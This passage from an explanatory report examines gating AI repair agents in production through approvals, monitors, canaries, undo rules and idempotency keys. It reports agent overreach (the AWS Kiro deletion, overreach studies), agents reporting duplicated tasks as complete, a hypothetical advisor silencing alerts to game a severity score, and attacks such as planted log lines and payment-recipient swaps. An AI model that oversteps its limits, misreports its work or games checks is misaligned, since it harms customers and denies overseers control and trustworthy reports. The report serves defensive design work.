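The August 2026 account has more favourable figures. In a trial with 1,053 paid testers, each session included one clearly dangerous command. The judge blocked 89% of these commands, and the testers caught 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own systems, so an on-call engineer might do better. If *c* were 0.136, the harm at which review becomes worthwhile would rise from 18 hours to nearly four days. That would be a reason to improve the review or refuse more actions, because the action is just as dangerous when the reviewer is poor.

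Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic also found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the harm. An outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt injection attempts, and none succeeded in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the judge, because only 0.09% succeeded without auto mode.

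All these figures come from the company that sells the product, and they concern coding, not repairs. Both accounts still advise people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. The decision rule supports that advice. If a judge misses 17% of wrong actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of good ones, *p* falls from 2% to about 0.35% among the actions it allows. With *H* at 10,000, human review of each allowed action still prevents 24 minutes of expected harm and takes 15 minutes.

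### How much to automate

Waiting for approval prolongs outages, so there is a case for automating more actions. Suppose the shop has 40 incidents a year that a mild, reversible action can fix. Using the earlier figures, reviewing every action results in about ten hours of outage a year, while running them automatically results in 48 minutes. With fewer requests to review, reviewers may also pay more attention to the important ones. Approving only the agent's overall plan can't replace approving each step because, as Microsoft's engineers note, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its plan between any two of them.

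The main reason to automate less is that a single irreversible loss can outweigh all those savings. At the shop, automation saves about 570 minutes a year. Destroying the customer data, a loss valued at 1,000,000 minutes, would cancel more than 1,700 years of savings. Good results so far provide little reassurance, because a disaster that rare would probably not have happened yet. Bilal and colleagues also find that evidence is much less complete for agents that change systems than for those that only read and diagnose.

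These arguments mostly concern different actions, so the shop can accept both. It should automate small changes that it can undo quickly, even if the advisor is sometimes wrong. It should keep blocking deletions, no matter how good the advisor's record is. Actions in between, such as draining a server or moving traffic, are harder to decide. The shop should start by requiring approval for these, because the harm from waiting is known and limited, while the harm from a wrong action is neither known nor limited.

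### Industrial control systems

*Operational technology* (OT) means computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as pumps, power lines and traffic signals. A wrong repair to these systems can injure people. Koutidis and colleagues warn that a mistaken security response could disconnect a sensor or stop a controller. They consider their closed action set suitable for OT but have not tested it on an OT system.

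The main US reference is SP 800-82 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), currently published as *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023). Private plants may use this guidance voluntarily, but it does not by itself bind them. According to Koutidis and colleagues, it limits automated containment in industrial control systems to actions that operators have vetted. On that reading, a plant could run an action automatically if its operators had approved that type of action in advance. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes new or expanded guidance on AI for the next revision.

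*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* gives more specific advice, though it is also non-binding. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT, where safety means protection from physical harm. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, and ASD's ACSC, its Australian counterpart, issued the guidance with seven other agencies, including the US National Security Agency, which announced it on 3 December 2025 (NSA, 2025).

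For other decisions, CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to limit, rather than ban, AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. If an AI system only makes recommendations, the plant's existing process for approving changes can cover them. If it alters control logic directly, the plant should define points at which a person must step in, such as when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with another sensor's. The agencies also prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI system without giving it permanent access to the control network, so the system can diagnose a faulty pump but cannot operate it.

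A person may react too slowly to be the only safeguard, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. CISA and ASD's ACSC therefore want a failsafe that returns control to conventional automation or manual operation, with thresholds that trigger it when the AI system performs poorly. For a web shop, stopping the advisor and waiting for an engineer is usually safe, though expensive. In a plant, the process keeps running while the engineer reads the proposal, so something other than the advisor must be able to keep the process within safe limits.

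## Making human approval a real check

When the gate sends a proposal to a person, the review helps only if that person stops bad proposals. The worked example for the decision rule assumed that reviewers catch 70% of bad proposals. People in recent experiments caught fewer, partly because of what they saw before deciding.

### What the approver needs to see

Suppose the shop's advisor wakes the on-call engineer at 3 a.m. with this message: "Checkout is unhealthy due to high memory usage. I recommend rolling back the recent configuration change. This is a safe operation." The message has two buttons below it, Approve and Deny. The engineer can't tell which version the message refers to, what else the rollback would change, or why it is supposed to be safe. Finding out would mean repeating the investigation, so it is easier to click Approve.

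A better request for the cache repair might look like this (the figures are invented):

| The approver needs | The request shows |
|---|---|
| The exact change | Cache limit from 8 GB to 2 GB, no other setting |
| The target | Three copies of checkout in production, one at a time |
| Evidence for | Memory began to climb after last evening's change to this limit |
| Evidence against | The engineer who raised the limit wrote that the database was overloaded |
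| The rehearsal result | Memory stayed level and database replies slowed from 20 to 26 milliseconds, at half the evening's peak traffic |
| The undo plan | Set the limit back to 8 GB, which takes two minutes but brings the fault back |
| The cost of waiting | About 40 payments fail each minute |

The engineer knows from the evidence against the repair to check the database's load before approving. The engineer can also see from the rehearsal result that the test was limited by its half-strength traffic.

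Trusted software should fill in as much of the approval request as it can. It can take the exact change from the dry run and the data on failed payments from telemetry. If the model wrote the whole request, a planted log line that influenced the repair could also influence its description.

The evidence should be easy to check. In an example from *Log-Insight* (2026), which describes a system for diagnosing incidents from logs, one machine's address appears in 15.3% of error logs and in no success logs. Engineers can reportedly confirm such figures in the log database in under 30 seconds. The diagnosis could still be wrong, because a fault elsewhere can also cause a machine to appear in many error logs.

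Disagreeing with the AI should be easy too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions marked as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. If Approve takes one click and Deny opens a long form, the shop can expect more bad approvals.

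In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about agents' permission requests. They recommend distinguishing a refusal of one action from a refusal of the whole approach. At the shop, a refusal could mean "don't restart this copy yet" or "stop trying restarts." A single Deny button doesn't separate the two, so the advisor may propose restarting another copy a minute later.

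### How often reviewers catch a mistake

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on a system's output and discount information that contradicts it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well people oversee a coding agent. Thirty-six participants each completed six short Python tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

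They fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. An approver's confidence is therefore weak evidence that a repair is right.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, but often in ways that could not reveal the defect, such as rerunning the supplied example. In five cases, their own test exposed the defect but they didn't recognise it. One task required adding up a customer's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have shown this. An engineer reviewing the shop's order-matching script needs the same kind of hint, such as a note that nobody has tested it on refunded payments.

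A recent failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

The 39% average also depends on the defects that Dissanayake and colleagues chose, since the rate for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but those groups had only seven and six people.

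*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) covers actions instead of code. Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of an agent's work, in which some actions went beyond what the user wanted (*overreach*). Participants who had to approve actions one by one allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw (40.3%).

On-call engineers may do better than these participants. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that found no bias all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Of the nine that found it, five used paid online workers with no stake in the result, and the three that tested experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. In *ARGUS* (2026), a study of a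 diagnosis tool at one company, the on-call engineers checked each proposed command before running it. But only six engineers took part, and their own organisation had built the tool they were assessing.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, so the shop shouldn't copy a catch rate from any of them. Until the shop has measured its own reviewers, it can reasonably assume a catch rate between 40% and 60%, though a tired engineer could do worse.

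### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* means that people pay less attention to each request as requests pile up. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The seven included running destructive commands and changing production settings.

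Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a small difference. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70% compared with 43%). Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than other developers for six of the seven kinds of action.

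These are self-reports, and approving a harmless, familiar action without much thought can be sensible. They also don't prove that fatigue is the cause. Earlier research found that people pay less attention to repeated security warnings, but Wu and colleagues list the effect of many approval requests in one session as a hypothesis to test.

Developers who inspected *diffs*, which show the exact lines a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to production settings without close review, possibly because a diff gives them something concrete to look at. This association supports putting the exact change at the top of the shop's request, though the survey can't show that doing so would make anyone more careful.

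The shop can also send engineers fewer requests by combining duplicates and automatically refusing hopeless proposals. It should not start approving an action automatically just because engineers keep clicking Approve. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. If the shop based its policy on those clicks, it would turn its least careful reviews into permanent rules.

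### Approving each step or the whole plan

An engineer who must approve every step gets many requests, each showing only a fragment of the repair. They might approve "drain server 2" and, ten minutes later, "drain server 3" without realising that only one server is left. An engineer who approves a plan instead sees the whole repair at once, but the agent may then do something the plan did not specify.

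In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), users could inspect an agent's written plan and add, delete or split its steps. A model then turned each step into an action and filled in the details. If a step needed two actions, the system could lose one of them. The model therefore still decided what would run after users had approved the plan's wording. At the shop, a model could turn the approved step "restore the earlier cache setting" into a limit of 2 GB or 2 MB.

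Writing general rules in advance is a broader form of approval, and it did worse in the overreach experiment. In an analysis of the first 94 eligible participants, those who wrote their own rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than those who approved actions one by one. They also allowed 66.8% of the overreaching actions that their rules sent to them for approval. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 40.3% for step-by-step approval, because each person's rules determined which actions they reviewed.

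Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming at intermediate points to confirming once at the end. Their preference doesn't show that they caught more mistakes that way.

The shop can combine the two methods by making the plan a list of exact actions with every argument filled in. The engineer approves the list, and the gate checks each action against it before the action runs. If the advisor revises the plan, approval for the remaining actions lapses and the engineer gets a new list. Any step that can't be undone still needs its own approval, because the results of earlier steps may change the engineer's decision.

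This also works for large repairs. After refunds, the shop has 2,800 orders to create, and nobody could carefully review 2,800 separate requests. An engineer can approve the exact script and list of charges together. Just before creating each order, software checks that nobody has refunded that charge since the approval.

### Tying an approval to one change

An approval is a judgement about a particular action in particular circumstances. If either changes, the engineer has not approved what is about to happen. For an approval *A*, the shop's gate should let an action run at time *t* only if

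*action(t) = action(A)*, *target(t) = target(A)*, *state(t) = state(A)* and *t ≤ expiry(A)*,

and only if nobody has used or withdrawn the approval. For a script, the software can compare *hashes*, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a single character. The *state* covers the facts that the approval depended on, such as the current cache limit and the version of checkout. It should leave out irrelevant details, or every small change in the system would produce another request.

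Suppose the engineer approves the change from 8 GB to 2 GB, but a colleague has just lowered the limit to 4 GB by hand and the crashes have stopped. The command and target are the same, but the repair is no longer needed. The gate should detect the new limit and require a new approval.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, found approval failures, all since fixed, in 17 security advisories for three agent products. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the agent then did. In the other five, the approval remained valid after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

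The gate must also find a single approval that passes every check, rather than combining valid parts of several. A mistake that Santos-Grueiro describes could happen at the shop. An engineer gives approval 3 when the configuration is at version 7. The configuration moves to version 8, and the engineer gives approval 4 but then withdraws it. If the gate checks separately for a live approval and for one that matches version 8, both checks pass, even though approval 3 is for version 7 and approval 4 has been withdrawn.

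A system should check an action against its approval at the moment of execution. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes an attack on browser-using agents in which a web page shows a harmless payment recipient until the person clicks Approve, then swaps in another as the form is submitted. The defence records the approved recipient and amount, compares them with the outgoing request, and stops the payment if they differ. The system that makes a change should likewise check the approval and apply the change as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, an engineer could withdraw the approval after the check and the change would still go ahead.

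Santos-Grueiro tested these checks in coding tasks that ended with an agent publishing a bug fix. In 12 cases, someone withdrew the approval before publication. A service that checked only whether the code and target had changed published all 12 fixes to production, while one that also checked the approval published none. In 11 of 12 cases where the agents weren't notified of the withdrawal, they then used a staging system they had separate permission to use, as their instructions allowed. The extra checks took less than a millisecond on average.

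### Missing and stale approvals

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, demonstrates expiry with an agent that responds to incidents. A *runtime monitor*, a program that watches a system as it runs and checks its actions against a rule, holds each repair until it has checked this condition:

*repair ⇒ approval within the last 6 steps and checkpoint within the last 3 steps*

The arrow means "only if", and a checkpoint is a recorded state that the system can return to. The approval has to come from software that validates it, so the model can't satisfy the rule by claiming that someone approved the repair.

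Ferrando ran four scenarios with a small language model. The repair went ahead when it had a recent approval and checkpoint. The monitor blocked it when there was no approval and when the approval was too old. In the fourth scenario, the monitor allowed the repair but blocked a report containing secret information.

Each scenario ran once, so the results show that the mechanism works but don't measure how often agents attempt repairs without a valid approval. The limits of six and three are only examples. They count recorded steps instead of minutes, so an approval could be hours old and still pass if the agent had done little since. The shop should limit approvals by clock time, perhaps to ten minutes for a cache change.

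An approval also has to be for the right incident. In another test, Ferrando had the agent obtain approval for incident A and then try to send a report about incident B. The monitor blocked the report. When Ferrando removed the incident labels from the monitor's input, the report went through, because the monitor could no longer tell an approval for A from one for B. If the shop had two outages in one night, an unlabelled approval to restart a service for one outage could be applied to the other.

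### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer failed in one region of mainland China. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists two conflicting accounts of why.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro, make certain changes, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro's approach was to delete and recreate the environment, which led to a 13-hour interruption. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Amazon employees described a second incident involving another tool, Amazon Q Developer.

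Amazon blames user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It calls the event extremely limited and says no customers contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". It is unclear whether Amazon denies that a second incident happened or only that it affected AWS.

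The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. The role determined what Kiro could do, and Kiro may still have chosen the deletion. Amazon's public reply doesn't address that choice, and neither account describes what the engineer saw before the change ran. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access. This would help under either explanation, provided the reviewer sees the exact change. A colleague would probably have questioned a request to "delete the production environment" but might have approved one to "fix the Cost Explorer issue".

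### Whose authority an approval carries

The rule that users get no more rights through the advisor than they have themselves must also cover approvals, so that only someone allowed to take an action can approve it. Otherwise, a support worker who isn't allowed to restart checkout could use the advisor's rights to do it, by asking for a restart and then approving it in a shared chat.

Microsoft addresses this risk with four roles for people who share an agent. Readers can watch but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change how it behaves for others. Operators manage shared settings but can't approve high-privilege actions. Administrators can approve those actions or delegate that right. A person's role determines which tools, credentials and memories the agent has while working for them. At the shop, an administrator could let the on-call engineer approve cache changes and single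 restarts for one shift.

Shared memory is a less obvious way for someone to use another person's authority. If the support worker tells the advisor that restarting checkout is always safe during the day, the advisor could cite that claim a week later as evidence in a request to an administrator. Microsoft therefore limits who can write to shared memory as well as who can approve requests.

The gate should look up the approver's identity and role itself, because a name in a chat message proves little. It should check again just before execution, in case the approver's shift has ended or an administrator has revoked their right to approve. If a repair can't be undone, someone other than the person who requested it should approve it. Requiring a second reviewer at 3 a.m. prolongs the outage, so the shop should not require one for a reversible change such as restoring a cache limit.

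## Executing in small steps, verifying the result and undoing it

Even after the on-call engineer approves lowering the shop's cache limit from 8 GB to 2 GB, the change can still go wrong in production for reasons that no test or rehearsal revealed, such as a rush of customers. Lowering the limit in small steps reduces how many customers a mistake affects, and recording the original limit lets the shop restore it.

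### From lock to commit

For the cache limit, the software that executes repairs would go through seven steps:

1. **Lock out other writers.** Nobody else, whether a person, an agent or a deployment tool, can change checkout's configuration for now.
2. **Record a checkpoint.** The software saves the current limit, the configuration version and the command that would restore them.
3. **Change a canary.** A *canary* is a small part of production that receives a change first. Here it is one of the three copies of checkout.
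4. **Compare the canary with the unchanged copies.** The software looks at failed payments, response times and memory over the same minutes.
5. **Expand.** If the canary does no worse, the second copy gets the new limit, and then the third.
6. **Watch for a set period.** The engineers choose its length beforehand, so that nobody stops early because the graphs look good.
7. **Commit or undo.** To commit is to accept the change and close the incident. Otherwise the software restores the checkpoint.

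The lock should expire by itself, or an advisor that crashes could keep engineers out during an outage. A slow command might then arrive after its lock has expired. Each lock therefore needs a number, and the configuration system should reject commands that carry an old number.

Holding the lock through a long watching period would stop colleagues from making other repairs. The shop can release it once all three copies have the new limit, provided the undo changes only the cache limit and runs only if the limit is still 2 GB. If a colleague has since set it to 3 GB, the software should ask a person instead of overwriting the change.

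A data repair can have a canary too. The script that creates 2,800 missing orders could create ten, wait for a check, create 100 more, and then do the rest. Some changes, such as altering a table that every copy of checkout uses, can't be made in small steps, so they depend more on the rehearsal and the undo plan.

### What a canary can reveal

The unchanged copies are a control. If payments slow down on all three copies, the evening rush is a likely cause, whereas a slowdown on the canary alone points to the new limit. The copies must be alike apart from that limit. A restart empties the memory, so if the canary had to restart to load its new limit, the fairest comparison is with an unchanged copy that restarted at the same time.

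A canary may also look healthy because few customers have used it. Suppose 1% of payments normally fail and the change doubles that to 2%. In 100 payments, there is about a 40% chance of seeing no more than one failure, the number expected without the change. In 3,000 payments, the canary would have about 60 failures instead of 30, a difference that is easy to notice.

The comparison is a poor test of effects on anything the copies share. If the extra queries from a smaller cache slow down the database, every copy slows down equally. The load also grows with each step. If the new limit adds 200 queries a second per copy and the database can handle only 500 more, two copies cause no trouble but the third overloads it. Before each expansion, the software should estimate the total extra load from its measurements so far.

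### Checking the result

Monitoring after a repair has to last long enough for the fault to return. If the cache grows by 1 GB an hour, it should reach the new limit and level off after two hours. A ten-minute check would show the same growth whether or not the repair had worked.

The checks should cover the fault, the customers and the neighbouring services. The cache limit can reuse the rehearsal's checks, including a restart, as in Incident-Arena. After the order-matching script has run, every unrefunded charge should have exactly one order.

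The advisor's report can't replace these checks. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, gave agents tasks such as billing customers and rolling out software, and compared their reports with a complete record of what happened. In 90% of the runs where an agent carried out an action twice, it reported the task as complete.

### A timeout does not prove that nothing happened

Suppose the script asks the shop's order system to create an order for charge 1047 and gets no reply. The request may have been lost, the order may have been created but the reply lost, or the request may still be waiting in a queue. The script receives the same timeout in each case. Sending the request again could create a second order, and giving up could leave the customer without one.

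Checking whether an action succeeded before retrying it often prevents duplicates. Li ran nine recent models through 25,930 episodes in a sandbox with six simulated services, and in most tests told them to perform each action exactly once. When an action had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models repeated it in only 0.5% of episodes, because they checked before retrying. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%.

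When the original request was still on its way, the same six models repeated the action in 56% of episodes, ranging from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. They checked, found nothing, and sent the request again, and both requests took effect. Waiting briefly didn't help, as all 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate.

Li proves that a better model cannot fully solve this problem by checking. Suppose a request times out at *t*<sub>0</sub>. In one case it is lost, and in the other it takes effect later, at *t*<sub>0</sub> + *δ*. An advisor that always completes the task within time *T* must resend by *t*<sub>0</sub> + *T* in the first case. Let *λ* be the delay before a completed action becomes visible to a check. If *δ > T + λ*, the advisor has seen the same things in both cases by the time it resends. It therefore resends in the second case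 too, and the action happens twice.

If the service guarantees that no request takes longer than *Δ*, the advisor can wait until *t*<sub>0</sub> + *Δ* + *λ* and then check safely. Few services offer this guarantee. When delays in the sandbox ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, even a policy that assumed a one-hour limit got only 84% of episodes right, and episodes took 50 minutes on average.

A dependable solution has to come from the service that receives the request. The sender attaches a label, called an *idempotency key*, to the request, and the service acts on each key at most once and answers any repeat with the original result. If the script labels its request "order-for-charge-1047", it can safely resend the request as often as necessary, even if the original arrives late. When Li made every service accept keys, duplicates from delayed requests fell from 61% to 9% of episodes. None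 of the 432 retries that reused the original key produced a duplicate. Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that had sent the first attempt without a key, and in two cases the agent had made up a new key for the retry. Trusted software should therefore derive the key from the charge number, without involving the model.

Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. Setting the cache limit to 2 GB twice has the same result as setting it once, but halving it twice turns 8 GB into 2 GB instead of 4. Even a repeatable command can reapply a change if a delayed copy arrives after the shop has undone it. The command should include the configuration version it applies to, so that the system rejects it after the undo.

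Having no way to check an action can even be safer than having an unreliable way. In Li's tests, the strongest models duplicated 13% of the actions they couldn't check, compared with 28% to 31% of the other actions that lacked keys but could be checked. When the models couldn't check, they usually asked the human operator.

### The no-regression rule in Stratus

An AI advisor can also use checkpoints to try several repairs in turn. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) presents the repair agent that Clark and colleagues later tested with newer models. It combines four agents, one each to detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo failed repairs. Only the repair and undo agents may change the system. A rule called *transactional no-regression* is meant to ensure that a failed repair never leaves the system worse than before.

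The rule needs a measure of how bad things are. Chen and colleagues define the severity of a state *s* as

*μ(s) = w<sub>1</sub>·|A| + w<sub>2</sub>·|V| + w<sub>3</sub>·|L|*

where *|A|* is the number of active alerts, *|V|* is the number of broken service commitments (such as a promised response time), and *|L|* is the lost capacity, counted in unhealthy machines. The weights are positive numbers that reflect how much each item matters. If the whole system is down, the severity is infinite.

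The rule rests on three assumptions:

- **One writer.** Only one agent at a time can change the system.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo restores the recorded state exactly.
- **A bounded attempt.** Each attempt contains at most *K* commands. Chen and colleagues set *K* at 20 after testing different values.

Each attempt is a *transaction*, a group of commands that the system either accepts as a whole or reverses as a whole. The repair agent records the starting state, *s<sub>pre</sub>*, and runs its commands. It then measures the new state, *s<sub>post</sub>*, and commits only if the system has not crashed and

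*μ(s<sub>post</sub>) ≤ μ(s<sub>pre</sub>)*.

Otherwise the undo agent restores *s<sub>pre</sub>*.

Chen and colleagues call a state *visible* if it occurs outside a transaction. They prove by induction that the severity of a visible state never exceeds its starting level, *b*. At the start, the severity equals *b*. Now suppose that some later visible state has a severity of at most *b*. The next visible state can come about in three ways:

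- An agent only reads something. The state does not change, so the severity is still at most *b*.
- A transaction commits. The commit rule ensures that the severity has not risen, so it is at most *b*.
- A transaction fails. The undo restores the earlier state exactly, so the severity is again at most *b*.

This holds for every step. The same argument proves the slightly stronger result that severity never rises from one visible state to the next. The proof does not use the limit of 20 commands, which only restricts how much can happen before the next measurement.

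Stratus records the state of each object before changing it, and undoes changes by restoring the objects in reverse order. It rejects any action that can't be undone or replaces it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. The shop's cleanup script could do the same with old cache files, although moving them within the same disk would free no space until someone emptied the backup folder.

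### A failed repair that returns the score to 15

In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an agent tries to repair a service by installing a new *image*, a packaged version of the program. It stops every copy of the service, switches to the new image and starts three copies. The image is faulty, and the severity score rises from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so the commit rule rejects the repair and the undo returns the score to 15.

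The paper gives only the scores. The counts in this table are invented, with weights of 1, 2 and 3, to show how such scores could arise at the shop:

| Moment | Alerts (×1) | Broken commitments (×2) | Lost copies (×3) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 4 | 4 | 1 | 15 |
| All copies stopped | 5 | 5 | 3 | 24 |
| Faulty image running | 9 | 6 | 3 | 30 |
| After the undo | 4 | 4 | 1 | 15 |

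The proof counts only the first and last rows as visible, but customers also experience the middle two. Suppose 120 customers try to pay each minute. With one of three copies down, about 40 payments fail per minute, and during the failed repair all 120 fail. If the attempt lasts six minutes, the shop loses 480 more payments than if the advisor had done nothing, yet the visible score never rises.

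The limit of 20 commands does not prevent this, because a single command can take an hour. Retries add to the harm, since each failed attempt can have its own hidden peak. The shop should add a time limit for each attempt and a severity ceiling that triggers the undo immediately, without waiting for the last command.

A canary deployment would help even more. One copy of checkout is already broken, so the advisor could install the new image there first while the other two copies keep serving customers. The faulty image would then do the shop almost no harm.

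### Where the guarantee ends

The severity score can fall even if the system hasn't improved. If the advisor silenced the four alerts in the first row, the score would drop from 15 to 11 and the rule would commit the change. It would also commit a change that silenced the alerts and broke one more service commitment, because the score would still drop to 13. The advisor therefore must not be able to edit alert rules, and the gate should compare each part of the score as well as the total. The rule also commits a repair that leaves the score unchanged, so passing it doesn't mean the fault is gone. Stratus checks for that separately, requiring the alert to clear, users' requests to succeed and the system's components to be healthy.

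The proof also assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it. In production, more customers arrive and disks fill up, so severity can rise while the agents only read. Stratus prevents its own agents from writing at the same time, but that alone does not stop a human engineer or an automatic scaling tool from making changes. If one of them adds a fourth copy of checkout during an attempt, the measured improvement may not come from the repair, and a full undo may remove the extra copy.

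Most importantly, the proof fails wherever the undo is imperfect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfectly undoing every change is still a practical challenge, especially when a change involves an application's own data or outside systems. Li's delayed requests can make an undo fail, because a command that arrives after the undo changes the restored state. An undo can also fail after a total crash, when the rule requires one but the software that would perform it may be down as well.

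### What Stratus achieved with models from 2024

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus on the repair problems in the AIOpsLab and ITBench benchmarks, using models that are now old. The figures in brackets are for the best other agent tested with the same model.

| Model | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.2% (46.2%) | 50.0% (9.2%) |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% (7.7%) | 19.4% (not reported) |
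| Llama 3.3 | 23.1% (15.4%) | 28.0% (5.7%) |

The ITBench results overstate what Stratus could do, because they include the eight problems that an agent can solve just by restarting programs.

The best evidence that undo helps comes from a test of Stratus, using GPT-4o, on 13 AIOpsLab problems. Stratus solved 2 problems with a single attempt, 3 when it could retry but had to continue from the state the last attempt had left, and 9 with both undo and retry. Failed repairs evidently changed the system in ways that made the next repair harder. Although the test covered only 13 problems, the gap between 3 and 9 is large.

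Stratus took longer to achieve this success, averaging 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with less than 4 for the next best agent. It retried at least five times on more than 30% of problems. Those attempts harm nobody in a test system, but at the shop, an advisor should hand over to an engineer before its fifth failed repair.

### Restoring, compensating and effects that neither can repair

Restoring a state puts back what was there before. A *compensating action* is a new action that offsets an effect, such as a refund for a payment. Some effects can be neither reversed nor offset.

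| What the repair did | Possible remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Set the wrong cache limit | Restore the old limit | Payments that failed in the meantime |
| Deleted receipts | Restore them from a separate backup | Receipts newer than the backup are lost |
| Charged a customer twice | Compensate with a refund | The customer was short of money for some days |
| Sent 3,000 wrong emails | Compensate with a correction | Customers have read the first email |
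| Sent customers' data to a stranger | None | The stranger may keep the data |

Restoring too much can also do damage. If the shop restores its whole orders database to an hour ago, it erases every order placed since then. The undo should reverse only what the repair changed. The checkpoint must also be stored where the repair cannot reach it, unlike PocketOS's backups.

A compensating action is a change to production, with the same risks as any other. A refund can time out, and a careless retry can pay the customer twice, so refunds need idempotency keys as well. Compensation also doesn't erase the mistake. Li counts a double charge as a failure even if the agent refunds it, because the customer was charged twice.

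The gate should therefore record which kind of remedy exists for each action. Undoing a change to a setting is different from undoing a payment, and an engineer who approves the action needs to know which kind of remedy applies.

### Recovery after an interrupted action

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, October 2026) measures an agent's ability to do a task separately from its ability to recover from an interruption. The benchmark has 36 workflows in areas such as payments, databases and cloud services, and the main study uses 12 that were held out for testing. Each trial consists of two runs with the same starting conditions. One run proceeds normally, while in the other an action takes effect but the agent never receives the confirmation.

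The main study has 2,880 such pairs, run with two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B. The agents completed 83.54% of the normal runs. When the normal run in a pair succeeded, they completed the interrupted run only 46.72% of the time. An agent that retried every failed request caused duplicates in 53.33% of trials.

Attaching idempotency keys lowered duplicates only to 45.42%, because just three of the 12 workflows used services that honoured the keys. A company could easily make this mistake, since the key looks like protection even when the service ignores it. When Sah and colleagues later tested newer models with services that all honoured the keys, duplicates fell to zero and agents recovered in 97.24% of the pairs in which they could do the task normally.

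Without that change, the newer models did no better than the small ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 completed 79.20% of normal runs, but recovered in only about 21% of eligible pairs when they resent every failed request. Li's strongest models almost never repeated an action after a lost reply, probably because Li let the models decide whether to check first, whereas Sah and colleagues' basic method resends after any error. Li also found that automatic retries in the surrounding software cut the share of episodes with exactly the right effects from 72% to 50%. Before connecting an advisor to production, the shop should look for such retries in its tools and switch them off for any action that is unsafe to repeat.

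The moment of the interruption matters as well. Sah and colleagues tested the newer models on four workflows that could stop partway through a change. The table gives the share of eligible trials in which the agent recovered:

| Method | Before the change | Partway through | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resend after any error | 77.17% | 0% | 43.13% |
| Resend with a key | 77.42% | 0% | 45.98% |
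| Keep a local record of actions | 76.68% | 0% | 45.57% |
| Check, then resend | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Almost every method failed when a change was left half-finished. Checking first worked on only one of the four workflows, a cloud deployment in which the agent could see that the new service already existed and just had to switch traffic to it. In another, a code-management program had left behind a lock file that blocked every further attempt, and none of the methods gave the agent a way to clear it.

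This is a reason for the shop to divide a long repair into small actions that each happen completely or not at all. If each order has its own key and the order-matching script stops after 1,400 of its 2,800 orders, an engineer can run the script again from the beginning.

The averages are uncertain because they come from only twelve workflows. In the main study, the advantage of keys over plain resending was 10.72 percentage points, with a plausible range from zero to about 24. The individual workflows are more informative, because keys prevented every duplicate where the service honoured them.

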